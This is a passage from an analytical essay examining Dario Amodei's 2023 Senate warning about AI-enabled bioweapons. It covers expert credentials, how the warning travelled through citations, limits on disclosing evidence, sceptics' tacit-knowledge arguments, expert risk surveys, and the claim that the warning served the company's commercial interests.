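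Neither man offered evidence that the graduate students had done a worse job. A doctoral student who works at the bench every day might judge some troubleshooting answers as well as a senior consultant would. The better argument for Gryphon's people is that they knew the whole path to a weapon, including the later stages, in which, as Casagrande pointed out, scientists have no formal training. If so, the qualification that matters is biosecurity experience, which a law requiring only a doctorate in biology would not ensure.

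Amodei's point about a living process addresses a problem that a qualifications rule would not. Gryphon's study lacked a control group, and hiring more eminent biologists would not have fixed that. It needed someone who knows how to design an experiment with human participants. Separately, Blumenthal concluded that companies under economic pressure can cut corners on testing.

### What Casagrande's surprise is worth

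Casagrande told the Senate forum in December that he was "surprised and dismayed" by how capable the models were at providing critical information related to biological weapons. His surprise is more informative than his dismay, which is to be expected from someone who had spent his career worrying about such weapons. He knew which questions were hard, had expected the models to do worse on them, and changed his mind after seeing the answers, so he was not merely confirming a prejudice.

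How far should it move someone else? Suppose, with invented numbers, that a senator begins by thinking there is a 20% chance that the models are becoming seriously useful for misuse. If they are, a specialist who tests them will very probably be surprised, say 90% of the time. The answer then depends on how often the same specialist would be surprised by models that were not becoming dangerous:

| Chance of surprise if the models are not becoming dangerous | The senator's estimate after hearing of the surprise |
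|---|---|
| 10% | 69% |
| 60% | 27% |

In 2023, a biologist's astonishment on first using AI systems was probably weak evidence that the systems could help an attacker, because AI was surprising nearly everyone. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a review of AI dangers, describes a mid-2022 survey in which machine learning experts expected AI to need years before it could write a high school history essay. ChatGPT and GPT-4 did so within months. Even Bengio told the senators that ChatGPT had surprised him.

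Still, Casagrande was surprised by repeated answers to questions his team had chosen for their difficulty, not by a first impression of a fluent chatbot. A reasonable listener's estimate should therefore be somewhat above the 27%, though well below the 69%.

A later experiment gives another reason for caution. The nonprofit Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete basic laboratory tasks. All of them could use the internet, and some could also use LLMs. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked three groups to predict how many novices would complete all three core tasks. One group was superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions.

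| | Internet only | LLMs and internet |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists' median prediction | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters' median prediction | 8% | 16% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Biosecurity experts fell between the other groups. The groups were small (17 virologists and 30 people in each of the others), so the differences between them are uncertain. But the virologists were badly wrong even about novices who had no LLM, which suggests that people who mastered a skill long ago forget how hard it was to learn. An expert can therefore judge correctly that an answer is accurate but overestimate what a beginner could do with it.

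### Five tests for a layperson

The philosopher Alvin Goldman set out the senators' difficulty in general terms two decades earlier. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a novice can reasonably choose between two experts who disagree, when the novice cannot judge the subject and has no time to learn it. Another philosopher, John Hardwig, had called a layperson's trust in an expert "blind". Goldman thinks that is too gloomy. A layperson may lack the expert's reasons for a conclusion but still have reasons to think that the expert's reasons are good. He lists five places to look for them:

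1. **The experts' arguments.** A novice usually cannot check the technical premises, but may notice that one expert answers every objection and the other never does. Goldman treats this as a delicate sign, since a well-coached speaker can look better informed than they are.
2. **Agreement from other experts.** Numbers help only if the others reached their view at least partly on their own. If a second expert is just as likely to follow the first when the first is wrong as when the first is right, the second opinion adds nothing. Goldman's example is a guru with slavish followers.
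3. **Appraisals by "meta-experts".** These are people qualified to rate the expert. Degrees, professional accreditation and work experience count here, because they record earlier appraisals.
4. **Interests and biases.** Goldman cites a study of research on cancer drugs in which 38% of the reports sponsored by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those sponsored by drug companies.
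5. **Track record.** Goldman thinks this may be the best evidence of all. Only an astronomer can say today whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe in 2130, but anyone standing there on the day will be able to check.

*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* argues against asking laypeople to assess the experts rather than the issue, but grants that Goldman and his successors had very good reasons for this approach, given how large an advantage training gives experts.

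Unlike the listener Goldman describes, the subcommittee had no rival expert to compare, and the experts it was asked to trust were not present. Amodei's summary gave the senators little information for applying Goldman's four tests other than credentials, and nobody could check the forecast for at least two years. So at the hearing, they had to rely heavily on credentials.

### What the credentials covered

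Amodei described the specialists to the senators as "world-class". In Goldman's terms this is an appraisal, but it came from an AI executive, who is not obviously qualified to rank biosecurity specialists. The National Institutes of Health made a more informative appraisal when it chose Gryphon for the gain-of-function analysis, and a senator who knew the firm's name could have found that out in a few minutes. Amodei could also have helped the senators by mentioning the testers' qualifications, which would not have revealed anything dangerous.

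The testers' credentials were good, for anyone who got to see them, but they were in particular subjects. In *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, Mizrahi asks why anyone should assume that an expert's judgement is evidence for what the expert believes. The answer plausibly depends on whether the expert's field corrects its members' mistakes. A microbiologist who is wrong about a technique finds out when the experiment fails, but a specialist who is wrong about how a large biological attack would unfold may never find out, because such attacks are so rare. The testers' training therefore strongly supports the claim that an answer was accurate, but gives weaker support to the claim that it would have made an attack more likely.

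Credentials are also not enough to decide what to think when qualified people disagree. In March 2025 Anthropic was still consulting "world-class biodefense experts" about its models, and it described their conclusions as mixed. Amodei did not tell the senators whether the 2023 experts had disagreed with each other.

The specialists' advantage over the models has also shrunk since then. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) reports that within a year Claude went from scoring below world-class experts on a virology troubleshooting test to scoring comfortably above them, even though the experts were answering questions in their own specialities. Anthropic still had biodefence experts grade the attack plans that participants wrote in its controlled trials. But a grader who disagrees with such a model can no longer assume that the model is wrong,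 as they fairly safely could in early 2023.

### Biological judgement and AI forecasting

None of these qualifications bears on how fast AI would improve. In his written statement, Amodei fairly clearly presented the biosecurity experts as collaborators in the study of what current systems could do, and attributed the expectation of much better systems in two to three years to "Anthropic's projections". His own early work documenting the trend in AI progress was a relevant credential for that forecast. In his spoken remarks, though, he went from the experts to the findings to the forecast within a few sentences, and a listener could easily have thought that world-class biosecurity experts had predicted the attacks.

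It would have been a mistake to give the forecast extra credit for that reason. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, most of the 46 biology and biosecurity experts surveyed did not expect AI to match a top team of virologists on the same troubleshooting test until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025. Casagrande's surprise is a small example of the same underestimation. It makes his account of the answers somewhat more credible, but it also means that his earlier expectations about AI were wrong.

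AI researchers have not been reliable forecasters either. *The AI Risk Spectrum* describes a 2023 forecasting contest in which the forecasters underestimated progress on AI benchmarks and the experts underestimated it by more. Amodei's credential suited the question, but it did not guarantee that his answer was correct.

These mistakes were not all in the same direction. The biologists and the AI experts expected models to learn more slowly than they did, which gives no reason to think Amodei was exaggerating the pace. The virologists who predicted the results of the laboratory trial expected models to help beginners more than they did. Amodei's warning required both a forecast of what models would know and a judgement of what untrained people could do with that knowledge. Neither virologists nor AI researchers have proved dependable on the second question.

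## The objection that outsiders could not check the evidence

*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) argued that some models of the near future might be too dangerous to release as open-weight models, partly because they could help people build biological weapons. In November 2023, a blogger who writes as 1a3orn followed every citation on biological risk that he could find in this policy paper. He concluded in *Propaganda or Science* (2023) that none of them was good evidence for restricting open models, and that the best were Anthropic's statements, including Amodei's testimony.

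### Two tests for the evidence

1a3orn began with his "principle of substitution", under which the evidence would have to show uplift, meaning that a model supplies information people cannot easily get elsewhere.

Under his "blocker principle", the lack of that information must also be a real obstacle. The hard part of building an atomic bomb is probably getting refined uranium, so governments can control uranium without restricting physics textbooks. He argued that if something other than knowledge makes up 99.9% of the difficulty of a biological weapon, a language model can remove only the remaining 0.1%.

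1a3orn was right to ask about the other obstacles, but that arithmetic is slightly too simple, because obstacles can multiply. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one would-be attacker in ten can get the knowledge, and that one in 10,000 of those can overcome every other obstacle. One in 100,000 then succeeds. If a model gave every would-be attacker the knowledge, one in 10,000 would succeed, a tenfold increase, even though knowledge was never the main difficulty. Each attempt would still be very unlikely to succeed, so a legislator would also need to know how many people might try and how much harm one success could do.

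Amodei addressed substitution by saying that some of the knowledge was not on Google or in textbooks, but he gave the public no way to check this. In response to Anthropic's blog post, 1a3orn asked what a "small" effect meant, how confident the company was about the future, and whether the bad actor it imagined had textbooks and journal subscriptions as well as the internet. He also asked whether the experts had spent 150 hours looking for the same knowledge online. These were fair questions, and Casagrande acknowledged a month later that the red teaming could not settle how the model compared with a search engine.

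1a3orn judged Anthropic's material "more than zero evidence" but not a sound basis for policy. He compared relying on it to reasoning "I know a guy who said this, and he seemed pretty smart". Readers had a high-level conclusion from an unsigned blog post and a chief executive's summary, both based on data that, according to 1a3orn, nobody outside Anthropic could see. This slightly overstates the secrecy, since Gryphon's staff had done some of the testing and Anthropic had briefed officials, but a sceptical reader in November 2023 couldn't consult any of them.

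He did credit Anthropic's study with producing the only data in the chain of citations that might have shown open models to be safe, since a test is evidence for a conclusion only if it could also have come out the other way. Casagrande later said that his team would probably have called the risk low a year earlier, which suggests that the study could have turned out differently.

### From testimony to footnote

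The route from the hearing to the policy paper was short. It began with Amodei's written forecast, which applied only if safeguards were missing. The Washington Post's *AI leaders warn Congress the technology could be used to create bioweapons* (2023) covered the hearing the same day. In the text that IBJ, an Indianapolis business newspaper, reprinted under the same headline, Amodei predicts that malicious actors could use AI to help develop bioweapons within two or three years. There is nothing in it about a study, biosecurity experts, red teaming or Claude. (Other readers got more: Reuters' *US senators express bipartisan alarm about AI, focusing on biological attack* did mention the company's work with biosecurity experts.)

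Seger and colleagues then wrote that red teaming of Claude 2 had "identified significant potential for biosecurity risks", citing Anthropic's blog post and the Washington Post article. The article contains a prediction by the head of the company but does not describe any red teaming. The blog post does describe red teaming, but Anthropic found that the effects were "likely small today".

Both citations also lead back to one private study, so they are one piece of evidence, although they look like two. Goldman's point about agreement among experts applies here too, because a newspaper would have reported what the witness said whether or not the witness was right.

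Seger and colleagues also cited a paper by Jonas Sandbrink to support the claim that capable models could make biological weapons easier for non-experts to obtain. But Sandbrink had left open whether language models teach such subjects better than search engines do, and had called the risks "still largely speculative". Seger and colleagues wrote that GPT-4 could re-engineer "known harmful biochemical compounds", but the only passage 1a3orn could find in OpenAI's system card concerned compounds that were publicly available online. Several other citations led to the student exercise by Soice and colleagues, which had no comparison group that used only the internet.

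1a3orn called all this propaganda, which is too harsh. Elsewhere in the paper, Seger and colleagues quote Anthropic accurately and at some length, including the words "likely small today". In a footnote they deny claiming that existing models are too risky, and their main recommendation is that developers assess the risk before release. When commenters pointed this out, 1a3orn granted that he should have paid more attention to the distinction between current and future models. He still thought the paper made factual claims about models that might be far off while recommending action soon. One of the paper's authors accepted that he had a point about the quality of the biology literature and how strongly the paper had put its case.

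The chain of citations removed the hedges one at a time, though it did not turn a falsehood into a fact. A legislative aide who read only the sentence about Claude 2 would have thought Anthropic had reported a stronger finding than it did.

### Evidence too dangerous to publish

1a3orn had also criticised a newer experiment by SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, in which people with some biology training used an open-weight model to look for a route to a pandemic virus. One of the study's authors replied under his post, conceding that a group using only a search engine would have made the study substantially more rigorous, and that the study did not show current open models to be a significant danger.

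The author still defended the concern about future models, arguing that a language model is more like a cheap expert who can tutor a beginner than like a library. The author also asked whether people who were sure such models wouldn't help with bioweapons would bet that the models would have roughly no effect on drug research over the next three to ten years. 1a3orn answered that they might speed up laboratory work much as Excel does, and that speeding up everyone's work by 40%, including terrorists' work, would probably be good for the world. He expected few big breakthroughs from the models.

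Both sides could agree that the models would help with biology in general and still disagree about whether they would help attackers more than defenders. Checking the evidence matters so much because an argument from first principles is unlikely to settle that disagreement.

Another SecureBio employee raised the harder problem of information hazards, which are true information that could help someone cause harm if published. The commenter wrote that people who work on biological risk have often based their views partly on evidence they think is dangerous to share. A realistic account of how an untrained person could succeed in causing such harm might persuade a sceptic, but someone who wants to try might also read it. The commenter admitted that secrecy causes a problem even among honest people, because if an expert misreads a frightening example, nobody else gets the chance to notice the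 mistake.

1a3orn accepted that the problem was real. He answered that people who want laws passed based on secret information are making an extraordinary request in a democracy, and must be "absolutely above reproach" in their reasoning, evidence, funding and bias. He said they should make what they do publish easy to follow and state what would prove them wrong. They should also invite trusted people who disagree with them to work on the question with them, and pay them for their time.

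The standard of evidence should depend on what the law would do. A ban on releasing powerful open models would take away something valuable, so it needs evidence that its opponents can examine. The compulsory testing that Amodei wanted would produce some of the missing evidence, and a senator could vote for it while doubting his forecast. He also wanted to bar models that failed the tests, which is a more serious step. 1a3orn's standard seems about right for that part of his request, and Amodei did not meet it.

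### What Anthropic could have published

Anthropic called the details of its findings "highly sensitive", and some of them surely were. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes Anthropic, later sorted such details into three tiers in its *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*: what developers should publish, what they should share only with trusted networks, and what they should keep private. Anthropic did not have these tiers in July 2023, but they are a useful guide to how much it could have published safely.

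| Detail | Frontier Model Forum's usual tier | Amodei and Anthropic in July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Testers' expertise | Public | "World-class" and "top" experts |
| Model tested | Public, unless the results make that risky | Not named |
| An example question, with hazardous parts removed | Public | None |
| Main results in general terms | Public, unless the results make that risky | "Some" steps; expert-level answers "sometimes" |
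| The study's limits | Public | Comparison with a search engine still to come |
| Full account of the feared attack | Trusted networks | Not published |
| Exploitable weaknesses of a model | Private | Not published |

Most of what 1a3orn wanted to know falls in the public tier. The number of experts, their fields and the share of questions the model got right would not have taught an attacker anything about biology. A high score might draw attackers' attention to a particular model, which is a concern when anyone can download it. For this reason, *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models* (Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues, 2025) withholds the name of the open model tested, but it gives the number of prompts, the number of expert graders and the rating scales. The risk was smaller for Anthropic in 2023, because it alone controlled access to the version of Claude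 without safeguards.

According to the Forum, some experts want more openness when a company says that its model lacks a dangerous ability, while a company that finds the ability may choose to publish little beyond the overall level of risk. The tiers are a sensible way to avoid harm, but they give the public the least evidence when a company reports a dangerous ability.

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose a way round this in *STREAM (ChemBio)*. A developer would leave the sensitive details out of its public report and give them to an independent third party, such as a government institute, which would add its own public statement. Their checklist includes how many questions a test had, who graded the answers and how much the graders agreed.

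In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied the checklist to three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of the 23 criteria, 16 were fully or partly met by at least one report. None met the other seven, which included giving an example question and stating what result would have disproved the company's conclusion. Anthropic reported testing Opus 4 on 33 private bioweapons questions from Deloitte, which had bought Gryphon's assets the year before. Readers now knew how many questions there were, but still couldn't tell whether they tested recall of facts or reasoning and planning.

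More openness strengthened the warnings in two of the cases that Reed and colleagues describe, though sceptics might expect it to weaken them. OpenAI reported that o3 and its older model o1 both scored 59% on a virology test that asked for a single correct answer. When SecureBio ran its recommended version, which requires finding every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%, so the easier format had hidden an improvement. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added human scores, the model was ahead of the experts on three of the six tests and roughly level on the other three.

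### Letting some outsiders in

A closed briefing, such as those Amodei offered, can include details that a public report can't. The briefing would be a much better check if the audience included a biologist who doubted the conclusion and was free to say afterwards, in general terms, whether the evidence had changed their mind.

In its 2023 post, Anthropic itself called for new, impartial third parties to carry out national security evaluations, with safeguards for sensitive information. Governments have since taken on part of this role. In the United States, NIST announced in 2026 that a multi-agency task force would assess the national security risks of models before release, and leading American companies agreed to submit theirs, according to *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models*. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) shares its findings on biological risk directly with AI companies, British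 officials and allied governments.

Government testers are better placed to check the evidence than a company's own consultants, because they can see secret information and don't sell models. But if they report only to officials, the public still has to rely on a judgement it can't check. AISI does publish some of its work, including *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026), which describes a test of whether AI agents can reconstruct specialised biology software from limited public information. If agents can fill in what a paper leaves out, publishing only a partial description is a weaker safeguard.

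An evaluator that publishes under its own name comes closest to providing what the senators lacked in 2023. SecureBio tested two pre-release versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 between 2 and 9 April 2026, with the biological content filters off. The model outscored every human expert on SecureBio's fixed tests of biological knowledge, and its results on longer practical tasks were strong but less conclusive. SecureBio gives only summary scores so that developers can't train towards particular questions. Where disclosure is appropriate, it publishes its own report alongside the company's so that its findings aren't taken out of context. If Gryphon had published its own report in this way in July 2023, readers would have had Casagrande's caveats at the same time as Amodei's warning.

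Still, a week is a short time, and evaluators need a company's permission to test a model without its safeguards. Seger and colleagues also warned that developers may pick "friendly" assessors who share their worries or depend on their money.

### What outsiders still cannot see

Anthropic now publishes far more than it did in 2023. In its system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic judged that the model could help with known chemical and biological weapons but had not crossed the next threshold, for novel ones. It called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". For Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic again admitted "some uncertainty" and kept the same biological safeguards. These statements are franker than anything in the 2023 testimony, and outsiders can assess them. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* examines one such judgment and notes that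 the newest automated test for the higher threshold dated from May 2026.

Anthropic still makes the judgement. In the summary of the Mythos 5 card, the company cites outside testing by the evaluator METR to support its conclusion on automated AI research, but gives only its own view on biology. An outsider who thinks Mythos 5 has crossed the threshold, or is far from it, can't put the same questions to the model without its safeguards. Sometimes the public can't try the model even with safeguards. Anthropic published a system card for Claude Mythos Preview but gave the model only to a limited set of partners.

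Other AI companies have the same gap as Anthropic. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that leading companies' safety frameworks sometimes lack "genuinely independent audits", and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists the lack of detail in public safety results as an unsolved problem.

Outsiders have much better access to the safeguards on public models, because they can test those without asking anyone. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) describes putting 542 biology prompts to models from ten developers at regular intervals. In early November 2026, SecureBio saw one Anthropic model go from answering about 37% of the harmless prompts to 57%. This kind of monitoring can detect changes that a system card, written at launch, would miss, but it can't show what the model would do without its safeguards, which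 was the subject of the 2023 study.

One inexpensive measure would have made Amodei's forecast easier to check. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposal for reporting AI tests, suggests cryptographic commitments for material that a developer can't release. In July 2023 Anthropic could have put its questions, scores and definition of "all the missing pieces" in a file and published the file's hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the contents. In 2026 it could have shown the file to a trusted auditor, who could have used the hash to confirm that nobody had changed the file, though not to judge whether the questions were good.

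1a3orn's idea of adversarial collaboration is better for that. A biologist who doubted the warning and one from Gryphon could have agreed on the questions, a comparison group with a search engine, and what result would change each of their minds. Both could have seen the dangerous material under a confidentiality agreement and published a joint statement that left it out. There is no public sign that Anthropic tried this with the 2023 study, although it would have required little compared with the laws the company was asking for.

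## Biosecurity scholars who doubted the warning

Anthropic could easily have found a specialist who doubted the warning. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, an associate professor at George Mason University in Virginia, had interviewed former scientists from the American and Soviet biological weapons programmes, and in 2014 she published *Barriers to Bioweapons*, a book on why such programmes so often fail. Four months after the hearing, she told Semafor that people imagine new technologies developing in a straight line and forget the difficulties their users face. Her doctorate is in economics, so she would be a poor judge of whether Claude had answered a virology question correctly. But she had studied the problems people face even when they have the right answers, which Amodei's warning left out.

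### What the weapons programmes lacked

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley agrees with Amodei that knowledge is a serious obstacle, and according to George Mason University (2024), she thinks it is the main one. But they disagree about whether anyone can get the necessary knowledge from text.

Her best evidence is a Soviet weapon that an institute in Russia designed and a plant in Kazakhstan was supposed to produce. She explains in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* that the plant received samples and extensive written instructions, but its staff could not make the weapon until some of the designers came to work beside them. Adapting the process to the new site took another three years, for a total of five, and the result differed from the original. A terrorist with a chatbot would have neither the state resources that the staff had nor instructions from people who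 had made the weapon work.

She gave more examples in an interview, Hear This Idea's *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*. One Soviet facility recruited leading civilian virologists, who needed about five years to learn weapons work even with experienced weapons scientists training them. American scientists told her they had needed about two decades to feel they knew enough. In ordinary science, too, a Belgian researcher spent a year mastering one basic technique in a New York laboratory but couldn't repeat it at home, possibly because the water was different.

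Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's explanation is tacit knowledge, which she thinks exists in several places. Some belongs to individuals, who may not realise that the way they do something matters. Some belongs to a team and largely disappears when the team breaks up, because no member has all of it. The rest is part of how an organisation works. A newcomer learns it by working alongside others for months.

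Secrecy makes this much harder. Leaders of a covert programme keep staff apart so that nobody can reveal too much, which also prevents one scientist from learning that another has solved the problem. They also tend to promote people for loyalty. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley said the South African programme at one point put a dentist in charge of a facility.

She doesn't expect language models to remove these obstacles. A beginner can't tell whether a model's advice is wrong, and even with perfect advice would still lack practical skill and wouldn't know how their laboratory differs from the one where the method was developed. An expert can make better use of the advice but still has to test it at the bench.

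The Soviet case is strong evidence that a set of documents was not enough, but weaker evidence about language models, which can answer questions. The designers who came to Kazakhstan brought their skills, but presumably they also answered questions that the instructions had not covered. The history doesn't show whether most of their value lay in those answers, much of which a sufficiently good model might have replaced, or in showing people what to do with their hands, where a model would have helped much less.

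### Other grounds for doubt

Michael Montague, a senior scholar at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, told Semafor of a different problem. He said nobody could predict how a pathogen would interact with human populations, even after a successful release. Virologists could not reliably anticipate the effect of each new strain of the COVID-19 virus, despite intensive study worldwide. This unpredictability should discourage an attacker who wants a particular result. It is less reassuring about one who wants only to cause harm and doesn't care how much, since an attack can also turn out worse than expected.

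Steph Batalis, a research fellow at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, doubts the assumption, shared by Amodei and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, that a lack of knowledge is what stops people from carrying out biological attacks. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, from early 2026, she points out that there have been fewer than a couple of dozen such attacks in history. She finds it hard to tell from so few cases whether knowledge or something else is the obstacle. American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in the biological and biomedical sciences every year, and hardly any of those graduates have attacked anyone. Batalis explains this by saying that people with the necessary skill rarely want to carry out an attack.

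This is a good reason not to assume that every capable person is dangerous. But Amodei's warning was about people who want to do harm and lack the skill, and the good behaviour of biologists is little evidence about them. He made this argument himself in a 2026 essay that Transformer quotes, saying that a powerful AI system lends intelligence to people who are malicious but otherwise average, and that he fears there may be many of them.

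Batalis also argues in *AI and Biorisk* that concentrating on AI alone may distract from basic gaps in biosecurity. For example, when Transformer's article appeared, no American law required companies that make DNA to order to check what their customers were buying. None of Amodei's three requests to Congress would have closed this gap.

### Whether the senators should have been told

Semafor reporter Louise Matsakis wrote that AI researchers worried about biological weapons rarely mentioned such arguments in the work she read, although the arguments came from biosecurity specialists. Amodei's testimony fits her description. He told the senators that missing knowledge was one of the things keeping the country safe, but did not mention that some specialists thought hands-on skill, teamwork and stable organisation were the harder part.

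This is partly excusable. Amodei had a few minutes to speak, a witness isn't obliged to argue the other side, and the subcommittee could have invited a biosecurity scholar. Most published doubts about language models in particular also came after July 2023.

But the general argument about tacit knowledge had been in print for nine years, and it bears directly on whether models with more information would enable people to do more. Gryphon had taken a position in an old dispute before it tested any model. In a 2019 paper, it predicted that new biotechnologies would reach people with little skill within a few years. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thinks that analysts have made this kind of prediction since the 1980s and have usually been wrong. Yet Amodei had also appealed to "world-class biosecurity experts", and a senator who knew nothing of the field would naturally assume that such experts broadly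 agreed.

Amodei should have told the senators that some specialists doubted his warning, and one sentence in his written statement would have been enough. Janet Egan and Eric Rosenbach included such a caveat in *Biosecurity in the Age of AI*, a short policy brief published by the Belfer Center that November. They quoted Amodei's forecast and added that it was not clear that know-how from AI, together with the tools then on sale, would be sufficient for the risk to materialise. A similar sentence would not have damaged his case for testing models, since disagreement among specialists about what a model lets people do is a reason to test it.

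### The reply from troubleshooting

Gryphon's findings partly answer Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's doubts. The postdoctoral-level troubleshooting that Casagrande reported is close to tacit knowledge and is the kind of help the plant in Kazakhstan needed. Models have since become much better at this, and OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of the specialists on one difficult test of virology troubleshooting.

Jasper Götting of SecureBio, who worked on that test, told Transformer that the result initially shocked his team. He came to suspect that people call such knowledge "tacit" because no human can hold so many scattered facts without years of experience to connect them, while a language model can. If he is right, some of what looked like skill was information that nobody had put together. Richard Moulange of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, has gone further and discussed the end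 of the tacit-knowledge barrier with 80,000 Hours.

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley responds that analysts have quietly narrowed the term to mean laboratory tips that someone could write down. She grants that such knowledge exists and that people can pass it on in words, but she thinks most of what matters is different. This seems right as far as it goes. A high score on written questions shows that a model can diagnose a problem from a good description. The beginner must still notice that something is wrong, describe it accurately and carry out the remedy.

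Laboratory trials like Active Site's, which compare beginners with and without a language model, could settle much of the disagreement between the two sides. If Ben Ouagrham-Gormley is right, the model should make little difference, however good its answers look to an expert. If troubleshooting advice can replace experience, the group with the model should do clearly better, and its lead should grow as models improve.

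RAND's early experiment, which Gryphon helped with, asked teams to plan an attack but not to carry out any laboratory work, so its results can't show what anyone could have done in a laboratory. Casagrande reported preliminary results in which the teams with a language model planned the operational side significantly better but the scientific side no better. In the published study, which had 45 participants, Peppin and colleagues report no significant advantage for the model.

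Even a laboratory trial would test only part of her argument. A few weeks may be too short to learn skills that she thinks take many months, and trial participants have good equipment, legal supplies and no need to hide. They are also usually beginners, while most of the specialists who spoke to Transformer were more worried about people who already have training. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley wants researchers to observe working scientists who use AI and record what it helps them with and where they get stuck. Casagrande had asked for large controlled comparisons in 2023, so both camps wanted better evidence of a similar kind.

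### What specialists said in surveys

A few named scholars on each side don't show where most of the field stands. *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) was the largest survey on the question when it came out. It covered 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalists who had done very well in forecasting tournaments. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the study, 59% of the experts knew both biosecurity and laboratory biology, and 78% had doctorates. Some came from leading molecular biology laboratories. Others came from think tanks and workshops on AI and biosecurity, and they may be more worried than the average biologist.

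Williams and colleagues asked experts for the probability that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. They then asked how it would change in 13 scenarios in which language models had gained some ability, and again with various protective measures in place. The median baseline estimate was 0.3%. It rose to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists at troubleshooting.

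In another scenario, where AI enabled half of non-experts to make a live virus, the median was 1.25%. It fell to 0.4% if companies made their safeguards hard to get around and the law required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders.

Two other surveys included similar questions. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) asked only about epidemics started by lone attackers or very small groups. Parry and colleagues counted accidents as well as attacks, and included outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage.

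| Survey | Respondents | What AI can do in the scenario | Baseline risk per year | Risk in the scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Williams and colleagues | 46 experts | Match a top team of virologists at troubleshooting | 0.3% | 1.5% |
| Righetti | 6 specialists and 5 superforecasters | Coach people in laboratory work and in planning an attack | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| Parry and colleagues | 47 experts and 30 superforecasters | Make novices five times as likely to complete basic laboratory tasks | 0.3% | 0.7% |

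The medians are fairly close together, but individual estimates vary very widely. In the survey by Parry and colleagues, a quarter of respondents put the baseline at 0.005% (1 in 20,000) or lower, while another quarter put it at 1% or higher, which is at least 200 times as high. In October 2025 the *International AI Safety Report 2025* still described the evidence as "limited and contested".

Tacit knowledge apparently doesn't explain most of this disagreement. Active Site's trial found no significant benefit from the models of mid-2025, much as Ben Ouagrham-Gormley would have predicted. Parry and colleagues then surveyed their respondents again. Of the 65 who replied, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median fell only from 0.3% to 0.2%. Some respondents may have expected later models to do better, or have been thinking of trained attackers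 all along.

All these numbers are also less reliable than they look. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley once asked a former Soviet weapons scientist whether terrorists could make a particular weapon, and he replied that it would be easy. When she had him go through the work stage by stage, he thought of something else they would need to know at each stage, and he eventually conceded that it was not so simple. American veterans reacted the same way. An expert's estimate may therefore depend a good deal on how much of the process they thought through before answering.

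Compared with these surveys, Amodei's warning looks typical in its direction but extreme in its timing. Most specialists agreed that more capable models would raise the risk severalfold. But the experts in the 2025 study mostly expected the abilities they were asked about to arrive between 2030 and 2040, while Amodei had told the senators to aim for 2025 or 2026. His date was unusual but not necessarily wrong, since models had already reached at least one of those abilities by April 2025.

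It is harder to compare how likely Amodei thought an attack was, because he gave no probability. A senator who heard him speak of "many more actors" carrying out large-scale attacks would probably have imagined something much likelier than a 1.5% chance of such an epidemic in 2028. That risk is still not small, because at 1.5% a year the chance of at least one such epidemic in ten years would be about 14%, compared with 3% at the baseline rate. Amodei's written forecast applied only if nobody put suitable safeguards in place. This makes it much closer to what the specialists said than the version he read aloud, since they too expected good safeguards to remove most of the added risk.

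## The objection that the warning served the company

The specialists who doubted Amodei's warning mostly argued about laboratories and skills. Other critics accused Anthropic of using the warning to seek regulatory capture, in which an industry steers regulation to serve itself at the public's expense.

A frontier developer could gain from such a warning partly through publicity. When a company predicts that its models will soon provide knowledge that only specialists have now, it also tells customers and investors that those models will be very capable. Most manufacturers couldn't advertise a product by describing the harm it might do, but an LLM developer could, because the model's usefulness and danger come largely from the same knowledge.

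New rules could also hurt smaller rivals more than the company that asked for them, because much of the cost of compliance doesn't depend on a company's size. In a hypothetical case where the required safety tests cost $5 million, they would take 0.5% of revenue at a company with $1 billion in sales, but 50% at a start-up with $10 million.

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without paying Anthropic. If Congress required safeguards that users could not remove, few open models could comply, and Anthropic would have fewer free competitors.

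### Money and open models at the hearing

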